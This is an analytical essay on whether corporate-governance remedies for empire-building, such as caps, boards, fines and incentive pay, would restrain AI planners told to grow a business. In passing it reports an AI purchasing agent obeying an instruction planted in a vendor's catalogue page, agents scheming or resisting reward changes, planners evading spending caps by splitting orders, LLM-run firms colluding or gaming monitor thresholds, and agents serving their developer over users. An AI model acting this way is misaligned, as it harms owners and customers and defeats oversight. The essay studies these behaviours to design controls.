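# Which corporate remedies for managerial empire-building work on AI planners told to grow

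## Empire-building, its five remedies, and a planner told to grow

Empire-building is the expansion of an organisation beyond the size that benefits its owners. Company managers usually do this by investing, for example by buying another firm, opening another division or continuing to drill for oil when the owners would have done better to take the money out. Economists treat it as one case of a general problem with delegation. Corporate governance, the set of rules and institutions through which owners control managers, offers several remedies, including boards, payout rules, debt, the threat of takeover and incentive pay. All of these developed around human managers. AI systems can now also pursue broad commercial goals with money to spend, and it is an open question which of these remedies would restrain one told to make a business grow.

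### Agency cost and free cash flow

The party that delegates a task is the principal, and the party that carries it out with some discretion is the agent. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another person to perform a service that involves some delegated authority to decide. If both sides pursue their own advantage, they argued, there is good reason to expect that the agent will sometimes depart from the principal's interests. Delegation therefore has a price, the agency cost, which they defined as the sum of three amounts:

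- monitoring, or what the principal spends to keep the agent in line;
- bonding, or what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation for bad;
- the residual loss, or the harm to the principal from the bad decisions that remain after all this spending.

Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" to cover budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules, as well as watching. Agency cost includes both the cost of monitoring and the residual loss, so a principal who eliminated the residual loss by checking every invoice could end up poorer than one who tolerated some waste.

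In large companies, the standard case, shareholders have little or no direct control over management decisions. Marks (1999), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, traces this to the difficulty that many small shareholders have in acting together. The managers own little of what they manage. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, set out to explain why such organisations survive even though the people who take the important decisions do not bear a substantial share of the resulting gains and losses.

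*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) identified free cash flow as the money that funds harmful empire-building. Free cash flow is the cash left after a firm has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital, which is the return its investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. A project that earns less than this makes the owners poorer even if it turns a profit. The firm therefore has no good internal use for free cash flow, and the owners would gain if the firm returned it to them. Managers tend to keep and spend it instead because, Jensen argues, size brings them power and pay.

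Jensen's main case was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which brought the companies large amounts of cash. Consumption then fell and exploration costs rose, leaving the industry with more refining capacity and more reserves than it could profitably use. The companies kept exploring anyway, and they also bought businesses in other industries. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought Reliance Electric and an office-equipment maker. Jensen cites estimates that each dollar the industry spent on exploration and development produced between 90 cents and less than 60 cents of value. Between 1975 and 1981, an oil company's shares also tended to fall when it announced a bigger exploration budget, whereas shares of industrial firms tended to rise on news of more investment. A fall in the share price reflects only what investors believed about the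 projects. The estimates of value per dollar are a more direct measure of what the spending was worth, though they too rest on forecasts of future cash.

The oil industry was highly profitable throughout because the average return on its resources had risen, even though the return on the next dollar invested had fallen. Anyone who looked only at total profit would have missed the problem.

The problem also extends beyond declining industries. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a review of research on payout policy, finds that firms in the distribution phase of the corporate lifecycle dominate the public equity markets by both value and earnings. These are mature firms that regularly have to decide what to do with surplus cash.

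### Five remedies

Each remedy below acts on the manager or the manager's options, and each relies on a usually unstated assumption about the manager.

A board of directors approves and reviews large decisions that the manager proposes and carries out. Fama and Jensen think this split between deciding and checking partly explains why firms with absent owners survive. It depends on the manager having to bring plans to the board before committing the money, in a form the directors can judge.

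A payout rule is a standing commitment to return surplus cash to the owners, through dividends or share buybacks, so that the manager cannot invest it. It depends on the manager being unable to replace the cash easily from another source, and on the manager keeping the commitment when a tempting project comes along.

Debt replaces that commitment with a payment due on a fixed date, and if the firm misses it, control of the firm passes to the creditor. This assumes the manager cannot cover the payment with new borrowing and would hate to lose the firm.

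The takeover threat comes from the market for corporate control, in which outsiders buy badly run firms and replace their managers. The threat works only if managers want to keep their jobs and can see a takeover coming early enough to change how they run the firm.

Incentive pay ties the manager's income to the owners' gains, most directly through shares. In leveraged buyouts, where investors buy a firm largely with borrowed money, Jensen found that top managers frequently received 15 to 20 percent of the equity. Incentive pay assumes that the manager wants money and cannot raise the figure that determines the pay without also benefiting the owners.

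The list is not complete. *The Separation of Ownership and Control* also covers legal duties, more power for shareholders and business failure. Jensen argues that business failure is not enough on its own, because competition, which should drive out wasteful firms, is often weak in the activities that generate free cash flow. A firm with a protected and very profitable core business can waste a good deal every year without coming near to closing.

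### The planner and its $4m

An AI planner is an AI system that breaks a broad goal into steps and commits money, computing power or other agents to them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025), a law article that applies agency theory to such systems, describes how they are usually built. A language model splits a large task into smaller ones, keeps the information it needs in an external store, and acts through other software, such as a search engine or, if the user has supplied the credentials, a payment service. AutoGPT, an early and not very reliable system from 2023, could already create further agents to take over parts of its work. Besides buying stock and advertising, a planner can therefore expand in ways that a manager cannot, by renting servers or launching more agents.

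In Kolt's leading example, a user tells an agent to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting from $100,000. That instruction raises many questions about which methods are permitted, but it has a target and a deadline. A growth mandate, by contrast, is an instruction to increase revenue, profit, users or some other measure, with no stated target or deadline.

Suppose a company puts an AI planner in charge of an online retail unit and tells it to grow revenue. The unit generates $10m of cash a year, and capital costs 10%. Each year the planner finds projects that cost $6m in total and return 15% a year for ever. The next $4m of projects also bring in customers, but they return only 4%. The planner spends the whole $10m because every project raises revenue.

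The owner's loss depends on what the projects are worth. An investment that returns a fixed sum every year forever is worth that sum divided by the cost of capital, here 10%. The $6m of good projects return $0.9m a year, so they are worth $0.9m / 0.10 = $9m. The other $4m of projects return $0.16m a year, so they are worth $1.6m.

| What happens to the cash | Cash used | Value to the owner | Gain or loss |
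| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good projects | $6m | $9.0m | +$3.0m |
| Weak projects | $4m | $1.6m | −$2.4m |
| Planner spends everything | $10m | $10.6m | +$0.6m |
| Good projects funded, $4m returned to the owner | $10m | $13.0m | +$3.0m |

The free cash flow is $4m a year, and each year's overspending destroys $2.4m. The example holds the unit's cash at $10m and ignores what the new projects add to it, which would only give the planner more to spend. The weak projects return 40 cents on the dollar, compared with an average of 60 to 90 cents for the oil industry's exploration. This comparison is a little unfair to the planner because the oil figures average good and bad spending together. Averaged the same way, the planner's spending returns $1.06 on the dollar.

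The overspending is hard to catch because the year's investments together return 10.6%, which is above the cost of capital. A report that gives one figure for the unit would therefore make the planner's spending look justified. Revenue is up, as ordered. Profit is up too, because a 4% return is still positive, so ordering the planner to grow profit instead of revenue would not reduce the overspending.

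The $2.4m is a residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense, meaning the owner's loss from the planner not doing what would have served the owner best. The planner's reasons don't affect the measurement. If the company has spent nothing on monitoring and the planner nothing on bonding, $2.4m is also the whole agency cost. A reviewer who stopped all the overspending would reduce that cost to $0.5m if the review cost $0.5m a year, but would raise it to $3m if the review cost $3m.

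### Limits, rewards and the test for transfer

The five remedies work in two different ways. A constraint remedy limits what the agent can do. For example, if the $4m leaves the unit's account before the planner can commit it, the planner cannot spend it, whatever its aims. An incentive remedy leaves the agent's choices open but changes what it gains or loses from them, as a bonus for returning the $4m would.

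The payout rule is a constraint and incentive pay is an incentive. The other three remedies combine both. A board that can veto a project constrains the manager, but it may also set the manager's salary. Debt is a constraint because interest payments take cash out of the manager's hands, and an incentive because the manager fears bankruptcy. The threat of a takeover is also an incentive, but an actual takeover removes the manager whatever the manager wants. Jensen and Meckling do not separate constraints from incentives, and count both budget limits and pay schemes as monitoring. There was less need to separate them for human managers, who could be assumed to care about money and their jobs.

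We cannot take this for granted with a planner. An incentive works only if the agent responds to something the principal can give or withhold. A constraint doesn't require this, but it depends on what the agent can do, and above all on whether the agent can find a way around it. For example, a cap on the retail unit's bank account does little if the planner can buy on credit from suppliers.

A remedy transfers if the conditions that make it work on managers also hold for AI planners. To check this, we ask how the remedy works, what must be true of the agent for it to work, and whether that is true of an AI planner. If a remedy works in two ways, as debt does, we ask these questions about each separately, because one may transfer without the other.

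To transfer, a remedy only has to work as well on an AI planner as it does on human managers. The oil companies had boards of directors while they were buying retailers and office-equipment makers, so a board that sometimes fails to stop a planner would do no worse than boards have done with people. A remedy that transfers can still be a poor choice if it costs more than the waste it prevents.

Of the four suspected differences between AI planners and managers, some would weaken a remedy and at least one would strengthen it.

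- A planner may have no wish for prestige, power or a higher salary; Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, hold that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so that the manager's taste for empire drops out.
- Its growth may be instrumental expansion, meaning that it acquires resources only because they help it to reach some other goal, such as the revenue figure in its orders.
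- Its actions may be cheaper to observe than a manager's, since, as Kolt points out, developers can design an AI agent to produce detailed records of what it does automatically.
- It has no labour market to return to and no reputation of its own to protect, and so it may lack career concerns, a manager's interest in performing well now because future employers will see the record.

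## The view that the remedies carry over because delegation is the same problem

The four suspected differences between planners and managers all concern the agent. Some economists, lawyers and computer scientists think the agent matters less than the arrangement it works under. An owner who hands over a task has to describe it in words or numbers that leave things out, and checking the work is expensive. They argue that both problems arise just as much when a machine takes on the task, so the tools economists and lawyers developed for human agents should apply to it too.

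### Contracts and instructions with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) starts from an unattainable ideal, the complete contingent contract. This enforceable agreement would align agent and principal perfectly by fixing the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete, and a large literature studies how people cope with the gaps.

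A reward function is the rule that sets how much each action in each situation is worth to a learning system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons contracts do. Designers get the function right for the circumstances they thought about and wrong for others, and better engineering will not remove the problem. The table lists four of their paired reasons, with added examples from the retail unit.

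| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps | An illustration from the retail unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can foresee every circumstance | The designer overlooks side effects | The order to grow is silent about long warehouse leases |
| Drafting costs time and money | So does engineering | The owner writes one line instead of a spending policy |
| A court could not verify the term | No known technique can teach the system the term | "Spend only as a prudent owner would" |
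| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward | The owner means to revisit the order next year |

The retail planner works from an order in plain English, which resembles a contract even more closely than a reward function does. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) extends the comparison to companies that adopt language models. Before adoption, a company cannot see what a model has learned, just as a buyer cannot see a used car's faults, so it can test the model and read the developer's documentation. After adoption, it cannot see everything the model does, so it checks the output. The paper sorts existing methods into these categories but does not test whether sorting them this way makes them work better.

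One parallel that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw bears directly on a growth mandate. Suppose an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one. If the principal pays for the measured task, the agent neglects the other. The principal may then do better with a weaker incentive on the measured task, even though the agent will perform it less well. They infer that an AI system trained or told to improve only what is measurable may get worse at what is not.

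In the retail unit, the owner can see revenue in the accounts every month, but whether a project justified its capital depends on cash that will arrive over many years. The growth mandate is based entirely on revenue. A weaker order might set a modest revenue target that the planner could reach with the $6m of good projects, leaving it no reason to spend the other $4m. The owner would have to guess the target, but guessing too low would cost fairly little here. If a low target led the planner to skip $1m of good projects, the owner would lose $0.5m, compared with the $2.4m it now loses on the weak projects.

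Another parallel arises when an owner signs a contract with a manager, then learns more about the business and wants the manager to do something else. The manager has rights under the old contract and will want payment to give them up, so the old terms set the starting point for the new bargain. A manager with a bonus of 1% of revenue would ask for compensation before agreeing to hand back the $4m. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, in what they describe as speculation, that an AI able to resist changes to its reward function may likewise have to be "bought out". The idea does not apply to the retail planner as long as the owner can rewrite the order, which makes the planner easier to redirect than the manager.

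Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argue that people fill the gaps in a contract with terms that nobody wrote down. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path, but a person paid only to move them will walk around it, because she assumes the contract implies that she should. She expects that breaking the vase would bring a bill, dismissal, a bad name or guilt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that the penalties other people impose "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They propose instead to build systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and that treat predicted condemnation as a loss.

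The vase example is less persuasive when the harm is over-expansion. Managers know the unwritten term that they should not waste the owners' money, but oil executives kept drilling. If unwritten terms only weakly restrain this kind of waste in people, a planner that lacks them is not much worse.

Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, asks whether the law and economics of corporate governance can help frame the problems of AI safety, and whether AI safety can clarify old governance problems. He wrote after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then reinstated him. Matteo Gatti's 2024 review in the online law journal Jotwell explains that Tallarita also relies on the theory of incomplete contracts. When something happens that the contracts don't cover, corporate governance gives one party the right to decide what to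 do with the assets. Tallarita doubts that this right would work on an AI that had become uncontrollable, and Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his conclusion that only governments can manage catastrophic risks in the long run.

He therefore accepts the likeness but, unlike others, is not reassured by it. His warning is about catastrophe, though, and an owner who can cancel a planner's payment credentials still has the right to decide.

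### Hanson and the burden of argument

The economist Robin Hanson gave the boldest version of the view in 2019, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was answering the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a scenario in which people gradually lose control. Christiano argued that machine learning would make easily measured goals easier to pursue, while goals hard to measure fell behind. He expected corporations that maximise measured profit to end up manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and he listed "companies obsessed with growth" among the patterns that tend to spread unless something suppresses them.

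Hanson treats Christiano's scenario as a prediction about agency. Because the principal cannot see everything agents know and do, they can earn more than they otherwise would, and economists call this extra an agency rent. The principal may also get less of what it wants, which Hanson calls agency failure. The scenario requires both rents and failure to grow so much as AI becomes more capable that people end up worse off than before.

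Hanson makes three points against this. First, agency losses plausibly grow roughly in proportion to how much gets done. Second, the literature identifies many things that make agency harder, such as hidden actions, noisy information about results and agents who can easily coordinate, but the agent's intelligence is not among them. Third, economic models of agency usually assume perfectly rational agents, in effect infinitely clever ones, and typically find limited losses. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to run the kingdom would do worse by choosing more capable ministers. He concludes that the burden of argument falls on anyone who thinks AI is radically different. Critics object that the literature cannot have covered every relevant combination of assumptions.

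The point about rational agents is the strongest of the three. If the agents in the models are already as clever as possible and the losses are still modest, greater intelligence alone cannot produce a disaster in those models. The point about scale is weaker, because Hanson offers it as plausible, not as a measured result. It also depends on the supply of good projects growing with the cash. If both doubled in the retail unit, the loss from overspending would double from $2.4m to $4.8m, and the owner's overall gain would also double, from $0.6m to $1.2m.

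Now suppose the cash doubles to $20m but there are still only $6m of good projects. If the planner puts the other $14m into projects worth 40 cents on the dollar, it produces $14.6m of value, and the owner is $5.4m worse off than if the cash had stayed in the bank. The loss compared with the best use of the money is $8.4m, 3.5 times as large as before. This is Jensen's free cash flow problem, from the same economic literature that Hanson cites. It counts against his assumption about scale but supports the broader view, because the loss grows without any change in the agent.

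### Scheming as hidden action and hidden information

Christiano's worry was about society as a whole. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the same economics to systems in which a supervising AI agent splits up a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their answers. A retail planner that launches separate agents for stock and advertising would be both an agent to the owner and a principal to its helpers.

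Proponents of this view argue that agency theory applies to an AI supervisor and its helpers if the helpers know things the supervisor doesn't and have goals that conflict with the supervisor's. The first condition is likely to hold because each helper sees material that the supervisor never reads. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a supervisor that tried to read everything would soon run out of room. If it could easily read everything, there would be less reason to delegate.

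For the conflict of goals, Rauba and colleagues cite research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its principal does not share. They argue that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring and that economists already have names for its two main forms. An agent that secretly acts against the principal during a task is a case of moral hazard, or hidden action, like an employee who slacks when nobody is looking. An agent that behaves well until it is trusted and then exploits that trust is a case of adverse selection, or hidden information, like a dealer who conceals a used car's faults.

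They take their proposed solution from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested agents to a desired result. A mechanism has a decision rule, which limits the possible outcomes, and a transfer rule, which assigns payments and penalties. These correspond closely to constraint and incentive remedies, respectively.

Their worked example is a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the mine yields $500. Without a bonus, the miner does not work hard, and the owner expects $1,000. If the owner promises to pay $100 for a $2,000 find, the miner works hard, and the owner expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

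The bonus works because the miner dislikes effort and wants money. The retail planner, by contrast, is if anything too industrious, and nothing in the example shows that it would value the $100. Rauba and colleagues reply to a related objection that developers train language-model agents to optimise objectives, so the assumption of a rational maximiser may suit them better than it suits people. That is a fair point about rationality, but it doesn't establish what a particular agent maximises. The work is a position paper with no experiments, and its list of mechanisms to adapt, including audits, reputation systems and tournaments between agents, is a research agenda.

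### Fines for firms run by language models

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, think training cannot guarantee good conduct once an agent has goals of its own. They propose adding an outside institution that watches what agents do and penalises violations. Its public rulebook, which they call a governance graph, lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the evidence that moves an agent from one to another. One program looks for violations and another applies the penalty.

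If the penalty for breaking a rule exceeds the most an agent could gain by breaking it, the agent does better to comply. The penalty has to be larger when detection is uncertain. If a violation brings in $100 and the institution catches half of all violations, the penalty must be at least $200. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may lack the moral commitments and concern for reputation that help keep people compliant, so they rely on formal penalties alone. They claim that this works whatever the agent's internal goals, but it works only if the penalty takes away something those goals depend on.

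Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this proposal in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*. They simulated markets with two goods and two firms, each run by a language model told to maximise profit. In every round the firms chose how much of each good to produce. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one good and leaving the other to its rival. Some pairs of firms had no governance, others had prompts that prohibited collusion, and the rest faced monitoring, warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit and, as a last resort, suspension. They ran each condition 90 times.

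| Regime | Mean collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion | Mean total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No governance | 3.10 | 50.0% | $79,829 |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% | $76,711 |
| Monitoring and fines | 1.82 | 5.6% | $66,815 |

Monitoring and fines reduced the mean score in all six combinations of 2025-generation models. The written prohibition made no reliable difference, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. This is discouraging for an owner who plans to restrain a planner by adding "but don't waste money" to its orders.

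The experiment does not yet show that fines would stop over-expansion. The monitoring program looked for specialisation and market concentration, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built the collusion score from the same two quantities, so some of the improvement may come from firms learning to stay below the thresholds. They list such gaming among the limitations. The fines also reduced profit, which the firms had orders to maximise. This shows that a penalty can influence an agent through its assigned goal even if the agent has no liking for money, but not how fines would affect an agent with other goals.

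The collusion was also not an agency loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense. Colluding raised the firms' profits, which would have pleased their owners, and harmed customers. The institution was enforcing a rule against agents that were serving their principals well, whereas the retail owner needs protection from the planner.

### Over-expansion without a taste for empire

This view implies that organisations grow too large because of how delegation is arranged, not because of human psychology. The agent spends someone else's money and is judged by whether a number goes up, and the owner cannot easily tell good projects from bad ones. On this view, the power and pay that Jensen blamed are only two of the things that can make an agent prefer spending cash to returning it, and an order to grow revenue is another. A manager on a revenue bonus and a planner under a growth mandate would therefore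 both spend the whole $10m.

This commitment can be tested. If the owner replaced the manager with a planner and left the surplus cash, the order to grow and the checking unchanged, overspending should stay about the same. If the owner then removed the surplus cash or changed the order, overspending should fall by about as much as it would have under the manager. None of these papers reports such a comparison.

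The view that delegation is the same problem also supports constraints better than incentives as remedies, because only constraints act on the delegation arrangement alone. Its proponents disagree about incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that outside penalties transfer easily to AI, while Pierucci and colleagues base their whole scheme on such penalties.

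## The view that limits and monitoring carry over but rewards and threats do not

One response to the disagreement about incentives is that limits and monitoring carry over to AI agents but rewards and threats do not. Darapaneni and colleagues argue for this view from the premise that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. They conclude that incentive pay "has no purchase" and that only monitoring and bonding remain.

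Jensen and Meckling used "bonding" for what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, but an AI planner owns nothing it could pledge. Darapaneni and colleagues instead use the word for limits that people build into the agent, so bonding in their sense is a constraint remedy.

### Losses without a conflict of interest

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an agent without interests still needs governing, because its decisions can depart from what the owner would have chosen. They give three reasons this happens. The first is a specification gap, where the instructions leave things out. For example, an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" may close them unresolved. The second is an information gap, where the agent acts on material that the owner never sees and might have rejected. The third is hidden action, where the owner sees results but not the steps and reasoning behind them.

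In the retail unit, the specification gap alone is enough to produce the $2.4m loss. Hidden action would cost the owner nothing if the planner had the right goal and good information, but it keeps the owner from noticing when either is missing.

Their example of an information gap is a manufacturer's purchasing agent, which may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees each. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and makes forty purchases at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

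All of those orders are within the limit. At that price, an order of 50,000 rupees includes an overpayment of about 8,300, so forty of them could waste some 333,000. The limit caps the loss on each order, but the total can keep growing until the review. A monthly budget would have protected the manufacturer better than a lower limit on single orders, because the agent could have stayed within a lower limit by ordering more often.

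### How much to leave unreviewed

Reviewing every order would have caught the problem on the first morning, at a price. Darapaneni and colleagues write the trade-off as a formula. Let *a* be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action when errors do not spread. A further number, β, measures how fast errors do spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then

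T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The first term is the cost of the reviews and the second is the harm from everything that escapes them. If β is zero, the answer is all or nothing: review everything when *h* exceeds *c*, and otherwise review nothing. If errors spread, each increase in freedom does more harm than the last. Letting slightly more go unreviewed saves *c* and costs h(1 + 2βa), and the two balance at

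a* = (c − h) / (2βh).

Suppose a review costs $100 and β is 1.5. If the expected harm is $30, the best share to leave unreviewed is 70/90, or 0.78. (Darapaneni and colleagues describe the harm in this case as a third of the review cost, but exactly a third would give 0.67.) If the harm is $80, the share drops to 0.08, and above $100 it is zero.

An owner who estimates the harm roughly right will do nearly as well as one who calculates the exact share of actions to review. In the $30 case, the best mix costs about $73 per action, while reviewing nothing costs $75. In the $80 case, the best mix costs $99 and reviewing everything costs $100, but reviewing nothing costs $200.

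The retail unit is closer to the all-or-nothing case because one weak project does not make the next one worse. If the $10m is split equally among 100 projects, each unreviewed project costs the owner $24,000 on average. Reviewing projects is worthwhile if it costs less than $24,000 per project and catches the weak ones.

Delegating through a chain of agents makes the problem worse. If, for illustration, 3% of the owner's intent is lost each time one agent instructs another, about 14% is lost after five handoffs and about 26% after ten. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that no agent pass on wider authority than it received, so a planner with a $50,000 limit could not launch a helper with a larger one. They acknowledge that their model is conceptual and that nobody has estimated its parameters.

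### Why a fine may do nothing

In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) approach threats through the law of remedies, which concerns what a court can do for someone who has been harmed. They point out that a programmer can keep a robot from running red lights in two ways. The first is an absolute rule against entering the intersection when the light is red, which works like an injunction, a court order not to do something. The second is a negative weight, a penalty that the robot sets against the benefit of arriving sooner. This works like a liability rule, under which people may act but must pay for the damage.

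A reward or threat affects a robot only if it enters the calculation the robot already makes. Lemley and Casey write that robots "won't reflexively care about money". A day-trading program built to maximise profit will avoid fines once its designers count them as costs, but no fine, however large, will deter a program whose calculation leaves money out. *Liability for Robots*, a law and economics paper, also starts from the premise that robots are insensitive to threats of legal liability.

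Whether a fine deters the retail planner depends on the wording of its order. A fine is an expense and does not reduce revenue, so a planner told to grow revenue has no reason to avoid one, except that paying it leaves less cash to spend. A planner told to grow profit does have a reason, as did the firms in the simulated markets, where fines reduced collusion. The claim that rewards and threats have "no purchase" is therefore too strong. But the owner has to make sure that the planner's goal takes the penalty into account, which is more a matter of rewriting the planner's instructions than of paying or punishing it.

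Owners may not know enough about an AI planner to realign its incentives well. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that a principal who wants to realign an AI agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do.

The law can still threaten the companies that design, own or operate a robot, and Lemley and Casey expect most deterrence to work that way. This may protect a pedestrian, but it does little for the retail owner, who both operates the planner and bears the loss, unless the owner can recover some of that loss from the developer.

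Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, take nearly the opposite position on rewards. They treat rewards for AI agents as free and unlimited, because raising one need not cost money. On that assumption, rewards should work better on AI than on people. Their position fits a developer who sets the rewards during training, while the view that rewards do not carry over fits a company that rents a finished model and controls little beyond the wording of its order.

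### Other people's interests

Even if an AI agent has no interests of its own, it may serve those of someone other than its user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and $425 and buys at $450, because the company that supplies the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, the legal duty to put the principal's interests first. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) adds that developers and deployers are not currently required to disclose such conflicts, and proposes a duty of loyalty for those who offer agents to consumers.

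A planner could overspend for the same reason, for example by renting servers from its own developer at too high a price. The conflict is then between the developer and the company using the planner, with the planner acting for the developer. A bonus for the planner would not reduce this overspending, but a limit on server spending would.

The duty of loyalty also suggests a reason not to give a program a financial interest. The duty exists because agents with a stake of their own may favour it over the principal's. Suppose the owner built a planner that sought money for itself, then paid it 1% of revenue. Even weak projects would raise its pay, so the owner would have created the conflict that the duty is meant to prevent. A share of the owner's true gains would be safer, but only if the owner could measure them.

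### The theory of delegation without pay

A principal who can neither reward nor punish can still decide what to permit. Economists have studied this problem since Bengt Holmström published work on it in 1984. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) consider a principal who faces a well-informed but biased agent and cannot commit to payments that depend on what happens. The principal commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks its favourite. If the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, the best set is everything between a lower and an upper limit. For an agent that always overspends, only the upper limit matters, so the set amounts to a spending cap.

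The standard case shows why a cap can beat both full freedom and a fixed budget. The right amount to spend, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for $10m. Only the planner knows θ, and it always aims to spend *b* more than that. The owner's loss is the square of the gap between actual and right spending, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The losses below are in these squared units, not in dollars.

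With full freedom, the planner spends θ + b every time, and the loss is always b². For b = 0.25, this is 0.0625.

The owner's best fixed budget is the average right amount, 1/2. The error is then the distance between θ and 1/2, and its square averages 1/12, or about 0.083. A fixed budget removes the effect of the planner's bias, but it also makes no use of the planner's information.

Now let the owner set a cap, *k*. If θ is below k − b, the planner reaches its preferred amount without touching the cap, and the loss is b². If θ is higher, the planner spends exactly *k*, and the loss is (k − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives

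L(k) = b²(k − b) + [b³ + (1 − k)³] / 3.

Calculus gives the best *k*, but a shorter argument does too. Changing the cap matters only when it binds, which is when θ is between k − b and 1. The planner spends *k* in all of these cases, so *k* should equal the average right amount among them, (1 + k − b)/2. Solving for *k* gives a cap of 1 − b. Substituting this into the formula gives b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3, or b² − 4b³/3.

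For b = 0.25, the best cap is 0.75 and the expected loss is 0.042. In half of all cases, the cap does not bind and the planner overspends by 0.25, which adds 0.031 to the expected loss. In the other half, the planner spends 0.75, which is between 0.25 too much and 0.25 too little and adds 0.010.

| Planner's excess, b | Full freedom | Fixed budget of 1/2 | Best cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
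| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Leaving the planner some freedom is worthwhile because its choices reflect what it knows. If the right amount this year is $1m, a planner that wants to spend $2.5m too much will spend $3.5m, which is closer to the right amount than a fixed $5m. This advantage shrinks as the bias grows and disappears at b = 0.5. From there on, the planner spends up to the cap whatever the right amount is.

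### How well the model fits a growth mandate

The model assumes that the planner always wants to overspend by the same amount, which does not describe the retail planner well. That planner would spend its whole $10m whether the right amount was $3m or $9m, so the owner cannot infer the right amount from its total spending. Any cap below $10m therefore becomes a fixed budget. The best cap equals the average right amount and leaves a loss of 0.083. A cap still helps this owner a great deal, but the argument for a generous cap fails. A $6m cap also does not guarantee that the planner will choose the good $6m of projects, because it ranks projects by revenue.

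The owner also has to know *b* to set the best cap. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment (2025)* criticises the classic models of delegation for assuming that the principal knows the agent's bias, which it considers unrealistic for AI. The formula shows what a mistake would cost. Suppose the owner expects a bias of 0.25 and sets the cap at 0.75:

- If the planner turns out to have no bias, the cap costs the owner 0.005.
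- If the bias is 0.4, the loss is 0.083, about half of what full freedom would have cost.
- If the planner always spends up to the cap, the loss is 0.146, and no greater appetite for spending can raise it.

Even a badly set cap limits the damage from a planner the owner has misjudged, but an incentive may not, because its effect depends on the planner's preferences, which the owner doesn't know.

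Bergemann and colleagues use the same squared losses with an unknown bias, and ask whether tests could help the owner set the limits. They assume that a capable system can hide its ability but a weak one cannot fake it. If more capable systems are also less biased, the owner can do as well as if it knew each system's ability and bias, because the systems that deserve more freedom can prove it. If more capable systems are more biased, testing is futile, because the owner would want to restrict the capable systems most and those systems would do better by appearing weak. The best policy is then to give all systems the same permissions.

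### Whether the limit holds

The main objection to this approach is that the theory assumes the limit holds. Once the owner sets the cap at 0.75, the planner in the model has no way to spend 0.80. A real planner might get around the cap by splitting a purchase into smaller orders or having a helper pay from another account.

Defenders can reply that enforcement is a separate, engineering question. The owner can use the theory to decide what to permit if the limits hold, but not to predict whether they will. This is fair, and a cap that sometimes fails may still be worth having. In the example with b = 0.25, the owner's average loss would be 0.052 if the planner evaded the cap half the time, compared with 0.042 if the cap held and 0.0625 if there were none. But the reply also makes the selective view conditional, because limits then carry over to AI planners only where somebody can enforce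 them.

Lemley and Casey are less confident than the view's supporters that limits carry over. They warn that ordering a robot not to do something "won't be trivial in many cases". People understand that "don't run a red light" allows an exception for escaping an oncoming truck, but a programmer has to spell that exception out. When systems learn their own rules, engineers also struggle to predict how a coded prohibition will interact with the rest of the system. Lemley and Casey therefore expect outright bans to be rare and most legal penalties to enter machines as costs.

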